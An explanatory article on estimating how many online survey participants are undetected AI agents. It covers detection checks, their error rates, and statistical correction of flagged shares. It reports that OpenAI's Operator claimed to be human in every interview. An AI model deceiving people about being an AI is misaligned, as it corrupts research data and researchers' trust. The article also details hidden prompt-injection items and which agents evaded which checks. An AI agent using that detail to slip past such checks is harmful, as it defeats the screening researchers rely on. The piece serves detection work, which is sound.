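# Estimating how many participants in an online population are undetected AI agents

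## What is being counted, and why is the flagged share not the answer?

Researchers, pollsters and companies learn much of what they know about people from volunteers and paid workers who answer questionnaires, sort images or take part in experiments online. Some of these participants may be AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks, such as completing a survey, by themselves. Their number is hard to establish because a capable agent's answers look like a person's. The quantity to estimate is the prevalence, the true share of a stated population that consists of AI agents at a stated time. Researchers can observe only the flagged share, which is the share of participants that a check marks as agents, rightly or wrongly. A check is any question, task, measurement or software test used to tell agents from people.

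People around the world complete about 5 billion online surveys a year, according to industry estimates cited in the textbook chapter *Finding Participants* (Moss, Litman and Robinson). Most of these surveys run through market research panels, whose members have signed up to receive surveys for small rewards. Aggregators such as Lucid (now owned by Cint) have no participants of their own and send each survey to whichever panels can fill it. A sample of 500 responses may come from more than a hundred panels, most of them unknown to the researcher. Another company may also sit between the researcher and the aggregator, as in the poll behind Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), for which CloudResearch supplied 11,114 US adults from Cint's marketplace. Academic researchers more often use platforms that deal with participants directly, such as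 Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a market for small paid tasks.

Almost anyone can join an opt-in panel, and some people join more than once. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) on bogus respondents includes a hypothetical case from Courtney Kennedy, Pew's methods director, in which someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, would collect $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by post from randomly chosen home addresses and gives each member one account and fewer than two surveys a month, so the same scheme would earn about $22 there.

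Worry about automated participants predates language models; in 2018 researchers feared that bots had overrun MTurk. It became more pressing in 2025, when Martherus, Podkul and colleagues had OpenAI's browsing agent Operator complete a questionnaire 100 times, with human help on only a few awkward items (*How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*). Later that year, Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* described an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

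### Who, or what, completed the survey

A completed survey may come from an attentive human, a careless or fraudulent human, an AI-assisted human, a scripted bot or an AI agent. In practice, checks do not reliably distinguish between them, and this was also true in the past.

Careless and fraudulent humans have caused most of the bad data. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that under 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science recounts the critics' reply in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*: Webb and Tangney had treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots, but people fail them too. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his team showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk respondents with a record of bad data, and 96% used the Indian English name where it differs from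 the American one ("brinjal" for eggplant). The team also invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews, and found people. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) reached a similar view in *The micro-task market for lemons*, from a survey of 2,000 MTurk responses in August 2018. Everyone they asked to take a reCAPTCHA, a test that uses mouse movements to tell people from programs, passed it. About a quarter of the responses still looked untrustworthy, mainly because of suspicious internet addresses.

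Some of this fraud is organised. *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2026) describes two market research companies that billed clients more than $10 million for work tainted with false survey data. Conspirators recruited paid survey-takers, whom they called "ants", and told them how to answer screening questions, how long to stay on a survey and how to hide their internet addresses. A check for odd timing or a masked connection may be unable to tell these people from machines.

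An AI-assisted human completes the study themselves but uses an AI model for some answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories to the studies they had submitted. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT one message and received one reply. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time spent on the study. These workers were consulting a chatbot on particular questions, and much of what they submitted may still have been their own.

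Scripted bots follow fixed rules and use no language model. A check that reacts to any automation will catch them along with AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found that the MTurk participants caught by its agent check behaved more like traditional bots than like agents built on language models.

The boundaries between the kinds are unclear. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) treats partial help and full delegation as two ends of a continuum with no clear cutoff. Some agents pause at a CAPTCHA, hand control to their user and resume afterwards. NORC's literature review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a report of the reverse, in which fraudsters answer the screening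 questions by hand and then let a bot finish. Any count needs a rule for such cases, and two teams with different rules can publish different shares for the same sample without either making a mistake.

### Three claims about AI in surveys

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the debate has run together three phenomena:

- LLM-assisted responding, in which a person uses a large language model (LLM) to help with answers, usually to open-ended questions.
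- Simple agentic survey completion, in which a person gives an agent the link to a survey and the agent completes it.
- Ecosystem-embedded autonomous completion, in which an agent takes surveys inside a managed panel with no human involvement.

An embedded agent faces obstacles that a single survey link does not present. Prolific and CloudResearch keep persistent identities for their participants, track their behaviour across studies, verify devices and look for anomalies across many completions. The agent would have to build a credible account history and avoid detection by these checks. On this reading, Westwood's experiments demonstrate simple completion but do not test the embedded case. Litman compares the two cases to a piggy bank and a bank vault.

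The reply's authors have a stake in the question, since one works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. The reply's distinction is still sound, because an agent's success on its builder's own survey shows what the agent can do but not how many agents are in use. But the reply leaves out an easier route into a panel. A person with a verified account and a long, honest record can pass each new survey link to an agent, and the account will still have a human history. The operator can also use someone else's account. Litman's team found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker identities for sale. The researcher then receives an agent's submission, whether or not any agent could have joined the panel unaided.

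### A share of what, when, and after which screening

In this invented example, 950 people each hold one account on a platform, and one operator runs another 50 accounts with AI agents. In one week, each person completes two surveys and each agent account completes 20. A person's browser sends the survey's server 100 requests per completed survey, and an agent's sends 200 because it reloads pages.

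| Unit | Total | Agent-run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 951 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Accounts | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Submissions in the week | 2,900 | 1,000 | 34% |
| Web requests in the week | 390,000 | 200,000 | 51% |

All four shares are correct. A platform deciding how many fraudsters to pursue needs the count of operators, while a scientist worried about contaminated data needs the share of submissions. The submission share for the whole platform may still differ from the share in a single study. If a survey accepts one response per account and closes when it is full, accounts that are always looking for work will tend to arrive early, so more than 5% of its sample may be agents.

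Real data show gaps of this size, at least for AI assistance. Of the 408 workers whom Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but assistance appeared in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. All 408 were weekly ChatGPT users, so the 68% does not apply to Prolific's workers in general.

Operators are the hardest unit to count because researchers see only accounts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on MTurk and Prolific. They found that 40.8% of their 49 MTurk participants had an internet address closely related to another participant's, while none of the Prolific participants did. Related addresses may point to one operator behind several accounts, but a family or a student residence can produce the same pattern.

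A prevalence estimate also needs a date and a population, because platform screening (the identity, device and behaviour checks a platform runs before researchers see any data) affects who is in the sample and changes over time. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, lists identity verification and more than 50 pre-screening checks, and says the company added a further check for non-human behaviour in February 2026. Prolific samples from January and March 2026 may therefore have been screened differently.

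Screening can greatly change the prevalence of agents. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are agents, and screening turns away 80 of the agents and 20 of the people, then 20 agents remain among 900 participants. Prevalence is 10% among applicants and 2.2% among those admitted. In the Pew poll, CloudResearch's prescreening system would normally have turned away everyone who failed it. Pew had the company admit them all for the test, and 5,369 of the 11,114 respondents had failed at least one check. A client buying the same sample in the ordinary way would have received only the other 5,745.

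### What a flag can and cannot tell

For a given population, the flagged share depends on the prevalence of agents and two rates. Sensitivity is the probability that a check flags a participant who is an agent. The false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a participant who is human. Some papers instead give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. If 50 of 1,000 participants are agents, a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4% flags 40 of the 50 agents and 38 of the 950 humans.

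| | Agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The flagged share is 7.8%, but the prevalence is 5%. Although the check wrongly flags only one person in 25, nearly half of the flagged participants are people, because people outnumber agents 19 to one. Deleting every flagged participant would discard 38 genuine responses and still leave ten agents among the remaining 922 participants.

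We also cannot tell from the 78 flags alone how many agents there are. If the check had a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a population with 100 agents would produce 78 flags, 60 for agents and 18 for people. A population with no agents would produce the same number if the false-positive rate were 7.8%. Until someone measures the error rates, the flagged share is equally consistent with a prevalence of zero, 5% or 10%. Once they are measured, a standard formula can correct for them.

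Measuring them takes a validation sample that includes both participants known to be human and participants known to be agents. Martherus and colleagues collected 100 completions by Operator and none by people, so they could show which checks caught that agent but could not estimate how often the same checks would flag a human. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person failed its tests for AI. At that rate, a survey of 1,000 people and no agents would yield about 24 flags. The rate may be higher on a real platform than among verified volunteers. NORC warns that screening can wrongly flag people with limited digital access and genuine respondents who make little effort.

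Different checks also pick out different participants. In one Prolific study, Rilla and colleagues included a hidden instruction that people do not see on the page but that could lead software to write "hazelnut". Sixteen participants, 1.6% of the sample, wrote it. Software also scored how human each participant's behaviour looked, and 2.7% fell below the researchers' threshold, including only two of the sixteen. The researchers also found identical nonsensical answers from a few participants who had passed every check. Those answers could have come from agents or from people sharing text, and the checks could not distinguish between the two.

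In the Pew poll, Mercer applied three screens to the same 11,114 respondents, and the shares flagged ranged from 18% to 64%. The screens were meant to catch bogus respondents of every kind, whether or not they used AI. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, flagged 18%. CloudResearch's prescreening flagged 48%. Matching names and addresses to a national file of registered voters flagged the 64% who had no match. Mercer notes that there is no direct way to know what proportion of the bogus respondents each screen caught, or how many valid ones it removed. Indirect evidence suggests that voter matching worked poorly. About half the sample had declined to give a name and address, and these people appeared less likely to be bogus than those who agreed. Removing the unmatched respondents raised the share who answered "yes" to at least ten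 of 15 yes/no questions, a typical habit of bogus respondents, from 7% to 12%.

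## Which checks tell an agent from a person, and how often do they err?

Every check relies on some difference between agents and people, such as what they know, how they move a mouse or how they write. Its sensitivity is high if most agents have the trait it flags, and its false-positive rate is low if few people have it. Many studies measure only one of these rates.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), a study for Prolific, tested how accurately seven detection methods in one survey distinguished AI agents from people. The human participants were 125 Prolific members with the highest approval ratings, and five AI agents completed the survey 25 times each.

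| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks (paired questions) | 30% | 15% |
| Questions people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Visual tasks | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |

The seventh method, Prolific's own test for automated browser environments, made no errors. Prolific offers that test to its customers, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. However, other teams have also found that attention checks miss most agents.

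### Questions and puzzles

Attention checks ask participants to choose a stated answer or to deny something impossible. Survey researchers designed them to catch careless people, but language models can easily follow simple instructions. Westwood's agent passed in 99.8% of 6,000 trials, so the checks had a sensitivity of 0.2%. Martherus and colleagues asked Operator about improbable activities, such as riding a dinosaur to work, and it gave the right answer every time. Gordon found a higher sensitivity, 32%, mainly because one agent, which Prolific had built itself, often failed. If people fail a check more often than agents do, as may now be common, a failure is evidence that the participant is human.

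A reverse shibboleth is a question that a language model can answer but most people cannot. Martherus and colleagues asked Operator for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language, and it wrote a correct one in 97 of 100 interviews. It answered two similar questions correctly every time. No people took the survey, so it could not measure how often these questions wrongly flag a person. When Gordon put questions of this type to both people and agents, 31% of the people failed to give the expected "I don't know", and about half of the agents' answers were not flagged.

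Researchers can also ask participants whether they are human. Operator claimed to be human in every interview, although none of its prompts told it to. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, by contrast, Xu and Malkin found that agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys not meant for them. A direct question may therefore catch some products reliably but miss others entirely.

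Visual tasks rely on a difference in how people and AI models perceive images. People answer from the picture itself, but models may report a famous optical illusion even when someone has altered the picture to remove it, because the original appears many times in their training data. Affonso turned six known weaknesses of this kind into survey questions called cognitive traps. Affonso's *Brief Commentary* reports that these traps caught 97.1% of 526 agents that researchers had deployed and flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people on Prolific. Traditional attention checks caught 2.3% of the same agents.

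Gordon used three tasks from Affonso's work and also caught every agent, but flagged 29% of the people, seven times Affonso's rate. This may be partly because participants had to pass all three tasks. If 11% of people miss each task, and the misses are independent, about 30% will miss at least one. Whenever a single failure is enough to flag a participant, adding a check can catch more agents but also wrongly flags more people.

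### Nine agents in one survey

Agents also differ from one another. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents with 3,242 US participants on Prolific. In October and November 2025, the participants completed a survey about AI. They listed up to five words or phrases they associated with AI, rated their trust, use, expertise and willingness to take AI-related risks, and explained their expertise rating in writing. In January and February 2026, the researchers had each agent complete the same survey 40 times.

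Each agent combined a language model with a software framework that lets the model operate a browser. Three open configurations used freely downloadable models and an open-source framework, and ran on the researchers' own computer at no cost beyond electricity. Two mixed configurations used a commercial model with the same framework. The other four were closed commercial products, which cost between $0.05 and $1.81 per completed survey.

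The survey contained sixteen pass-or-fail checks and two timing measures. The table shows the share of runs that each of six checks caught. None of the other ten caught any agent in more than one run out of 40.

| Agent | Type | reCAPTCHA | Duck drawing | Hidden box | Hidden instruction | Pasting | Admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | Open | 8% | 8% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
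| Ministral 3 | Open | 30% | 8% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Open | 10% | 43% | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed | 0% | 23% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser Use | Closed | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Perplexity Comet | Closed | 0% | 18% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT Agent | Closed | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
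| Manus 1.6 Lite | Closed | 100% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every configuration failed at least one check, and no check reliably caught them all. The duck drawing resembles the well-known picture that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, but it shows only a duck. It flags anyone who takes it for the ambiguous picture. It caught 14% of all runs, far fewer than Affonso's traps. The five open and mixed configurations read the page's code and could not see the drawing, so the check did not test whether they would confuse it with the ambiguous picture.

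Three of the checks (the hidden instruction, paste logging and reCAPTCHA) would together have caught all 360 runs. But a combination that catches every run is easy to find after seeing the results, and the researchers do not report how often their human participants failed each check. The rate could be high for pasting. In an earlier pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, and 31% of the responses in *A Penny for Your Prompts* involved at least one such action. Some of these people were probably using AI, but there is no evidence that they were agents. A rule that flagged every paste would catch two of the nine agents, but also a large minority of ordinary participants.

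### Hidden items

Jan Karem Höhne and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden-instruction item, which Rilla and colleagues tested side by side. One is an instruction to include something irrelevant in the answer, such as a favourite ice cream flavour. The other is an instruction to copy out the operator's instructions to the software. The three items of the second kind caught nothing in 360 runs, although earlier work had suggested that this kind would do better against advanced agents. Of the three items requesting irrelevant content, one caught every run by the open and mixed configurations but none by the closed products. The other two caught a single run between them.

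Results from other studies vary just as widely. *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys* (Wang, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) reported that hidden instructions detected answers generated by language models with more than 98% effectiveness. Operator, which appears to read a page much as a person does, did not follow the hidden instruction that Martherus and colleagues tested. Hidden instructions measure how a particular product reads web pages, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

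Hidden questions and boxes work on the same principle, except that software is caught simply by filling them in. Survey researchers often call them honeypots, a word that also refers to stand-alone decoy systems. *Don't Fall for the Honeypot Promise*, by the survey-fraud vendor ReDem, describes a study by Höhne's team in which two rule-based and two AI-based bots each took a survey 100 times. The hidden questions caught none of them. The invisible box in Rilla's survey caught 59% of runs and every configuration at least once.

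Few people should fail such items, since they cannot see the hidden text. But a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind users, may announce it. An AI-assisted human who copies a whole page into a chatbot may also copy the hidden instruction, and the chatbot's answer will look like an agent's. Rilla and colleagues made their hidden text impossible to select for this reason, but not every survey does so.

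### Browser tests

Other checks use details of the connection and browser rather than the answers. Martherus and colleagues found that all of Operator's sessions came from a narrow band of internet addresses belonging to data centres, with nearly identical device settings. Few people connect that way. But some agents run on the user's own computer, over its home connection and often in an ordinary browser.

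Commercial services combine many such signals. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, checks the reputation of internet addresses and the characteristics of browsers. Its service caught none of the nine agents in Rilla's survey. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), and the researcher chooses the threshold for flagging a session. Rilla and colleagues flagged scores of 0.5 or less and caught 34% of runs. Gordon set the threshold at 0.9 and caught 96%. The two studies tested different agents as well as using different thresholds. Gordon's agents scored 0.69 on average and people scored 0.98, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed many of those agents. The 0.9 threshold also flagged 7% of the people. Any check that produces a score can be made more sensitive by moving the threshold, so a sensitivity figure means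 little without the threshold and the false-positive rate.

According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), behavioural detection systems for two decades treated every visitor as either a human or a scripted bot. Newer classifiers can still confuse bots with agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes an experiment with twelve people, three scripted bots and three agents on a shopping website. Two of the classifiers trained on the data labelled 47 and 46 bot visits as agent visits, and a third labelled seven agent visits as bot visits.

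### Typing, pasting and mouse movement

People move a mouse in uneven curves and type one key at a time, with pauses, while many agents jump straight to the next button or insert a whole answer at once. In Gordon's test, people averaged 85 mouse movements per page and most agents made six to ten. Gordon warns that no single threshold will suit every survey, because the number of movements depends on the questions and page length. Mouse tracking also doesn't work for participants on phones.

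In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared behaviour with browser characteristics directly. They built a website on which seven agents and 56 undergraduates booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. Browser characteristics did little to separate agents that used the same browser, while typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the students and from one another. A classifier trained on these recordings detected all seven agents, and Cloudflare's service detected one. The classifier had the advantage of training on examples of each agent, and the result does not show how well it would detect an agent it had not seen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) similarly reports that all six agents it tested could be identified from their behaviour. Most relied on the keyboard, but one, Skyvern, moved the mouse much as people do.

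Logs of pasting and tab switching are older tools, and researchers have mostly used them to find AI-assisted humans. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports using a keystroke tool for this purpose in three Prolific studies with 928 participants. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who reported using AI or showed certain patterns of pasting, such as copying the survey's text and then pasting at least ten words from elsewhere. The flagged participants switched tabs more often than the rest, but tab switching alone produced many false positives and false negatives. Mouse clicks did not distinguish the two groups, which averaged 72 and 69. The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. The old practice of removing people who finish too quickly would have missed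 most of the flagged participants.

Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so their comparisons show only how well one sign agrees with another, and both signs could be wrong about the same person. A pasted answer looks the same in the log whether an agent inserted it or a person copied it from a chatbot, so a paste log alone cannot be used to count agents.

### Open text

Answers in a participant's own words should be harder to imitate than clicks on a scale, and in Rilla's survey they separated agents from people better than ratings or behaviour did. The researchers used software to turn each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how far each agent's average lay from the human average, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The median distance was 21.1 for open configurations, 16.9 for mixed ones and 16.0 for closed products.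 On timing and other behaviour, the open configurations were closer to people than the closed products.

The distances for text look larger than they are because the formula adds up the squared differences over 1,024 numbers and takes the square root, whereas a rating or a response time is only one number. A distance of 16 amounts to a typical difference of half a standard deviation in each number, because the square root of 1,024 is 32. A random group of 40 people would be about 5 from the human average by chance. The agents' text clearly did differ from people's, but we can't tell from a difference between group averages how many individual agents a text check would catch, or how many people it would flag.

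*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tests how well AI use by individual respondents can be detected. Its benchmark, ASURRE, starts with three real surveys from before 2020, when language models were not yet widely used, so the original answers are certain to be human. Models then produced three kinds of imitation: polished versions of a person's own answers, new answers written from the question alone, and whole questionnaires completed in the manner of a particular respondent.

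AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random AI response above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best existing detectors reached an AUROC of 0.93 on answers written from the question alone. On whole questionnaires, which come closest to what an agent would submit, the best detector in each setting averaged only 0.61.

The team's own method assesses a respondent's answers together. People skipped optional questions and gave very short answers more often than the models did. In a survey on mental health in the technology industry, the imitations answered ten open questions, compared with two for people. In a survey of PhD students, the imitations' shortest answers were six words long, compared with two for people. A score based on four such cues raised the average AUROC to 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 5% of people, it caught 27.7%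 of the imitations, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. In a survey with 50 such agents among 1,000 participants, it would flag about 14 agents and 48 people.

This result is much less encouraging than Rilla's. Rilla's agents had only an age and a gender to imitate, while each ASURRE imitation drew on a description of one real respondent. ASURRE contains only text, with no live survey page, so it cannot show how much a text check would add to the browser and behaviour checks. Its method needs several open-ended questions, and the AUROC fell to 0.66 when the team removed half of them.

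Human readers can spot some AI text, at least when nobody has tried to disguise it. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants already suspected because of pasting or their own admission, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of those not under suspicion named a scientist. In the Pew poll, Mercer classified 1% of open answers as probably AI-generated, and noted that these had a distinct style and that subtler ones may have gone unnoticed.

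### Known humans and known agents

All these error rates come from validation samples of known people and known agents, and both groups are hard to obtain. The simplest problem is sample size. The best result in Gordon's test was no false flags among 125 people, but a check with a true false-positive rate of 2.4% would still produce that result about one time in 20. A rate of 2.4% may well exceed the prevalence of agents on a well-screened platform.

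Researchers can be sure that participants are human if they watch them take the survey, but people may behave differently when watched. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, whom they randomly assigned to use a language model or not, hoping to train a detector on the results. Some habits common among online participants, such as browsing other websites during a survey, never occurred in the pilot. A tab-switching check tested on these students would have had a misleadingly low false-positive rate. Observed volunteers are probably also more attentive than paid workers at home, so testing attention checks and visual tasks on them would understate how often those checks mistake people for agents.

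Online participants behave more realistically, but some of them may not be human. An earlier version of Affonso's paper, *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps*, describes its 1,007 Prolific participants as "assumed human". The traps flagged about 41 of them. If ten of those were agents, the false-positive rate would be 3.1% instead of 4.1%. Gordon tried to avoid this problem by choosing people with the highest approval ratings, but they are probably more careful than the average participant. Answers that predate language models, like those in ASURRE, are certainly human. However, they can validate only text checks, and people's writing may have changed since. Mistakes about who is human also weaken detectors that learn from examples. ASURRE's method uses five known human respondents as its reference, and replacing two of them with AI imitations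 lowered its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.69.

The known agents are nearly always ones that researchers ran themselves. Most are consumer products or simple combinations of available parts, and the agents in a real panel may be better or worse at passing for people. Running the same agent many times does not help much. Martherus and colleagues judged that more than 100 interviews would have added little, because Operator answered the same prompt so consistently. Similarly, Rilla's 360 runs cover only nine agents, and the average over them treats all nine as equally common. With that weighting, the reCAPTCHA check caught 34% of runs. Its sensitivity would be 100% if every agent in the field were Browser Use and zero if all were Perplexity Comet. Nobody knows the actual mix, and it changes as new products appear.

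Excluding the agents that a check blocks can also make the check look less effective than it is. Rilla and colleagues piloted Skyvern but dropped it because it could not get past Cloudflare, so their finding that Cloudflare detected no agents covers only agents that had already got past it. They dropped another agent because it refused on ethical grounds to complete the survey.

Some published figures omit sensitivity. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers, which is separate from its test for agents, has a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are AI, and it depends on how many AI cases the test contained. These two figures imply that the check caught 46% of the AI cases if half the test cases were AI, but 91% if a third were. Someone using the check to estimate prevalence would need to know what share of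 the test cases were AI.

### The cost of removing real people

A researcher without a validation sample can still remove the flagged participants and check whether the remaining data look better. Mercer did this with the three screens in the Pew poll. The data are from November 2024, before browsing agents were widely available, but they show how false positives affect a survey.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
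|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0 | 1,963 | 5,369 | 7,137 |
| "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average order effect (percentage points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The order effect is the rise in an answer's share when it is listed first instead of last. Careless respondents tend to pick answers near the top, so a large effect is a sign of bad data.

Prescreening removed 3,406 more people than the trap questions did, for about the same improvement on these two measures. It cut the share of irrelevant or nonsensical open answers from 12% to 5%, while the trap questions cut it to 7%. Many of the extra people it removed were probably genuine. Voter-file matching did harm by removing everyone who had declined to give a name and address. On a question about undocumented immigrants, the order effect was only 2 points among those people, compared with 9 in the full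 sample and 14 among the respondents matching kept.

Screening also changed the poll's vote shares. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Screening gave Harris a lead of 3 points with trap questions, 6 with prescreening and 7 with voter-file matching. According to Mercer, Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents tended to say that they had voted for the winner. These two errors roughly cancelled out until screening removed the second.

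Trap questions flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer attributes this to bogus respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. The gap could also arise partly because the screens wrongly flag genuine Hispanic respondents more often than genuine white respondents, but only a validation sample with enough genuine Hispanic respondents could reveal this.

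## How is a flagged share corrected for the errors of the check?

Suppose that a check flags 60 of a survey's 1,000 respondents, and that validation has shown that it catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they usually correct for it with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from a single equation.

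Let p be the flagged share, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and π the prevalence. Flags come from two sources. Agents make up a share π of the respondents, and the check flags a fraction s of them. People make up the remaining 1 − π, and the check flags a fraction f of them. Therefore

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

which is the same as p = f + (s − f)π. With no agents, the flagged share would be f, and each percentage point of agents adds s − f points to it. Solving for π gives

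π = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, π = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.051, so about 5.1% of the respondents are agents.

| | Agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 19 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 51 | 949 | 1,000 |

If the researchers remove all 60 flagged respondents, about ten agents remain among the other 940 respondents, or 1.1%. Running the same check again would not find them, because they have already passed it.

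The check's sensitivity affects the estimated number of remaining agents even more than it affects the estimated prevalence. If the check caught only 40% of agents, the same 60 flags would imply a prevalence of 10.5%, about twice as high, and about 63 agents would remain after screening, six times as many.

### Sampling error

The flagged share varies by chance from one sample of 1,000 to another. Its standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. The correction divides by s − f, which is 0.78 here, so the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 0.96 points. An approximate 95% interval for the prevalence runs from 3.2% to 7.0%.

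This error grows as s − f shrinks. With the check in the example, one extra flag raises the estimated number of agents by 1/0.78, or about 1.3. If the check caught 32% of agents and flagged 14% of people, one extra flag would raise the estimate by about 5.6. The table takes error rates from Gordon's comparison, treats them as exact, and applies them to 1,000 respondents, 5.1% of whom are agents.

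| Check | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Standard error of prevalence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 1.0 |
| reCAPTCHA, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 7% | 1.1 |
| Visual tasks | 100% | 29% | 2.1 |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 6.3 |
| Questions people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 9.2 |

A check with a high false-positive rate can still give a usable estimate of prevalence. Most of the respondents flagged by the visual tasks would be people, so the tasks would be a poor basis for removing anyone, but they would measure prevalence three times as precisely as the attention checks.

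If s equals f, the flagged share is the same whatever the prevalence, and the formula divides by zero. If s is lower than f, the formula still works, but a lower flagged share means more agents. Westwood's agent failed 0.2% of attention checks. If people fail 14%, a population with 5% such agents would have a failure rate of 13.3%, and the formula could estimate the share of agents from that shortfall.

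### When the estimate is negative

With 15 flags instead of 60, the formula gives (0.015 − 0.02) / 0.78, or −0.6%. A negative estimate can occur by chance. If all 1,000 participants were human, the check would flag 20 of them on average, and 15 or fewer about 15% of the time.

Many researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so in a study where a language model judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. But a zero alone looks like a finding that there are no agents, so it is better to give an upper limit as well. For 15 flags in 1,000, an exact 95% interval is 0.8% to 2.5%, which the formula converts to −1.5% to 0.6%. The researchers could then report a prevalence between zero and 0.6%, if the error rates are right.

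They should also keep the negative value on record for anyone who later combines several surveys. If a hundred surveys like this one had no agents, their negative and positive estimates would average out to about zero. Setting every negative estimate to zero would raise the average to 0.2%, even though none of the surveys had any agents.

Three flags would be harder to explain by chance, because a false-positive rate of 2% would almost never produce so few. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) say in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* that an impossible estimate can mean that the error rates do not fit the population. In that case it may be better not to correct the share until the reason for the mismatch is known.

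### Error rates from small validation samples

So far the example has treated 80% and 2% as exact, but they come from validation samples. Suppose that the check caught 80 of 100 known agents and flagged 2 of 100 known humans. With n respondents, m known agents and r known humans, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/r ] / (s − f)²

The standard error doubles to 2.0 points, and the 95% interval widens to 1.3%–9.0%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the last term, the uncertainty about how often the check flags humans. Surveying 100,000 respondents instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only to 1.7 points, while testing the check on 1,000 known humans instead of 100 would lower it to 1.1.

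Known humans matter so much because even a small error in f applies to the roughly 95% of respondents who are human. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes only 2% of the variance. However, the formula accounts only for chance variation in which agents were tested, and agents in the field may be quite different.

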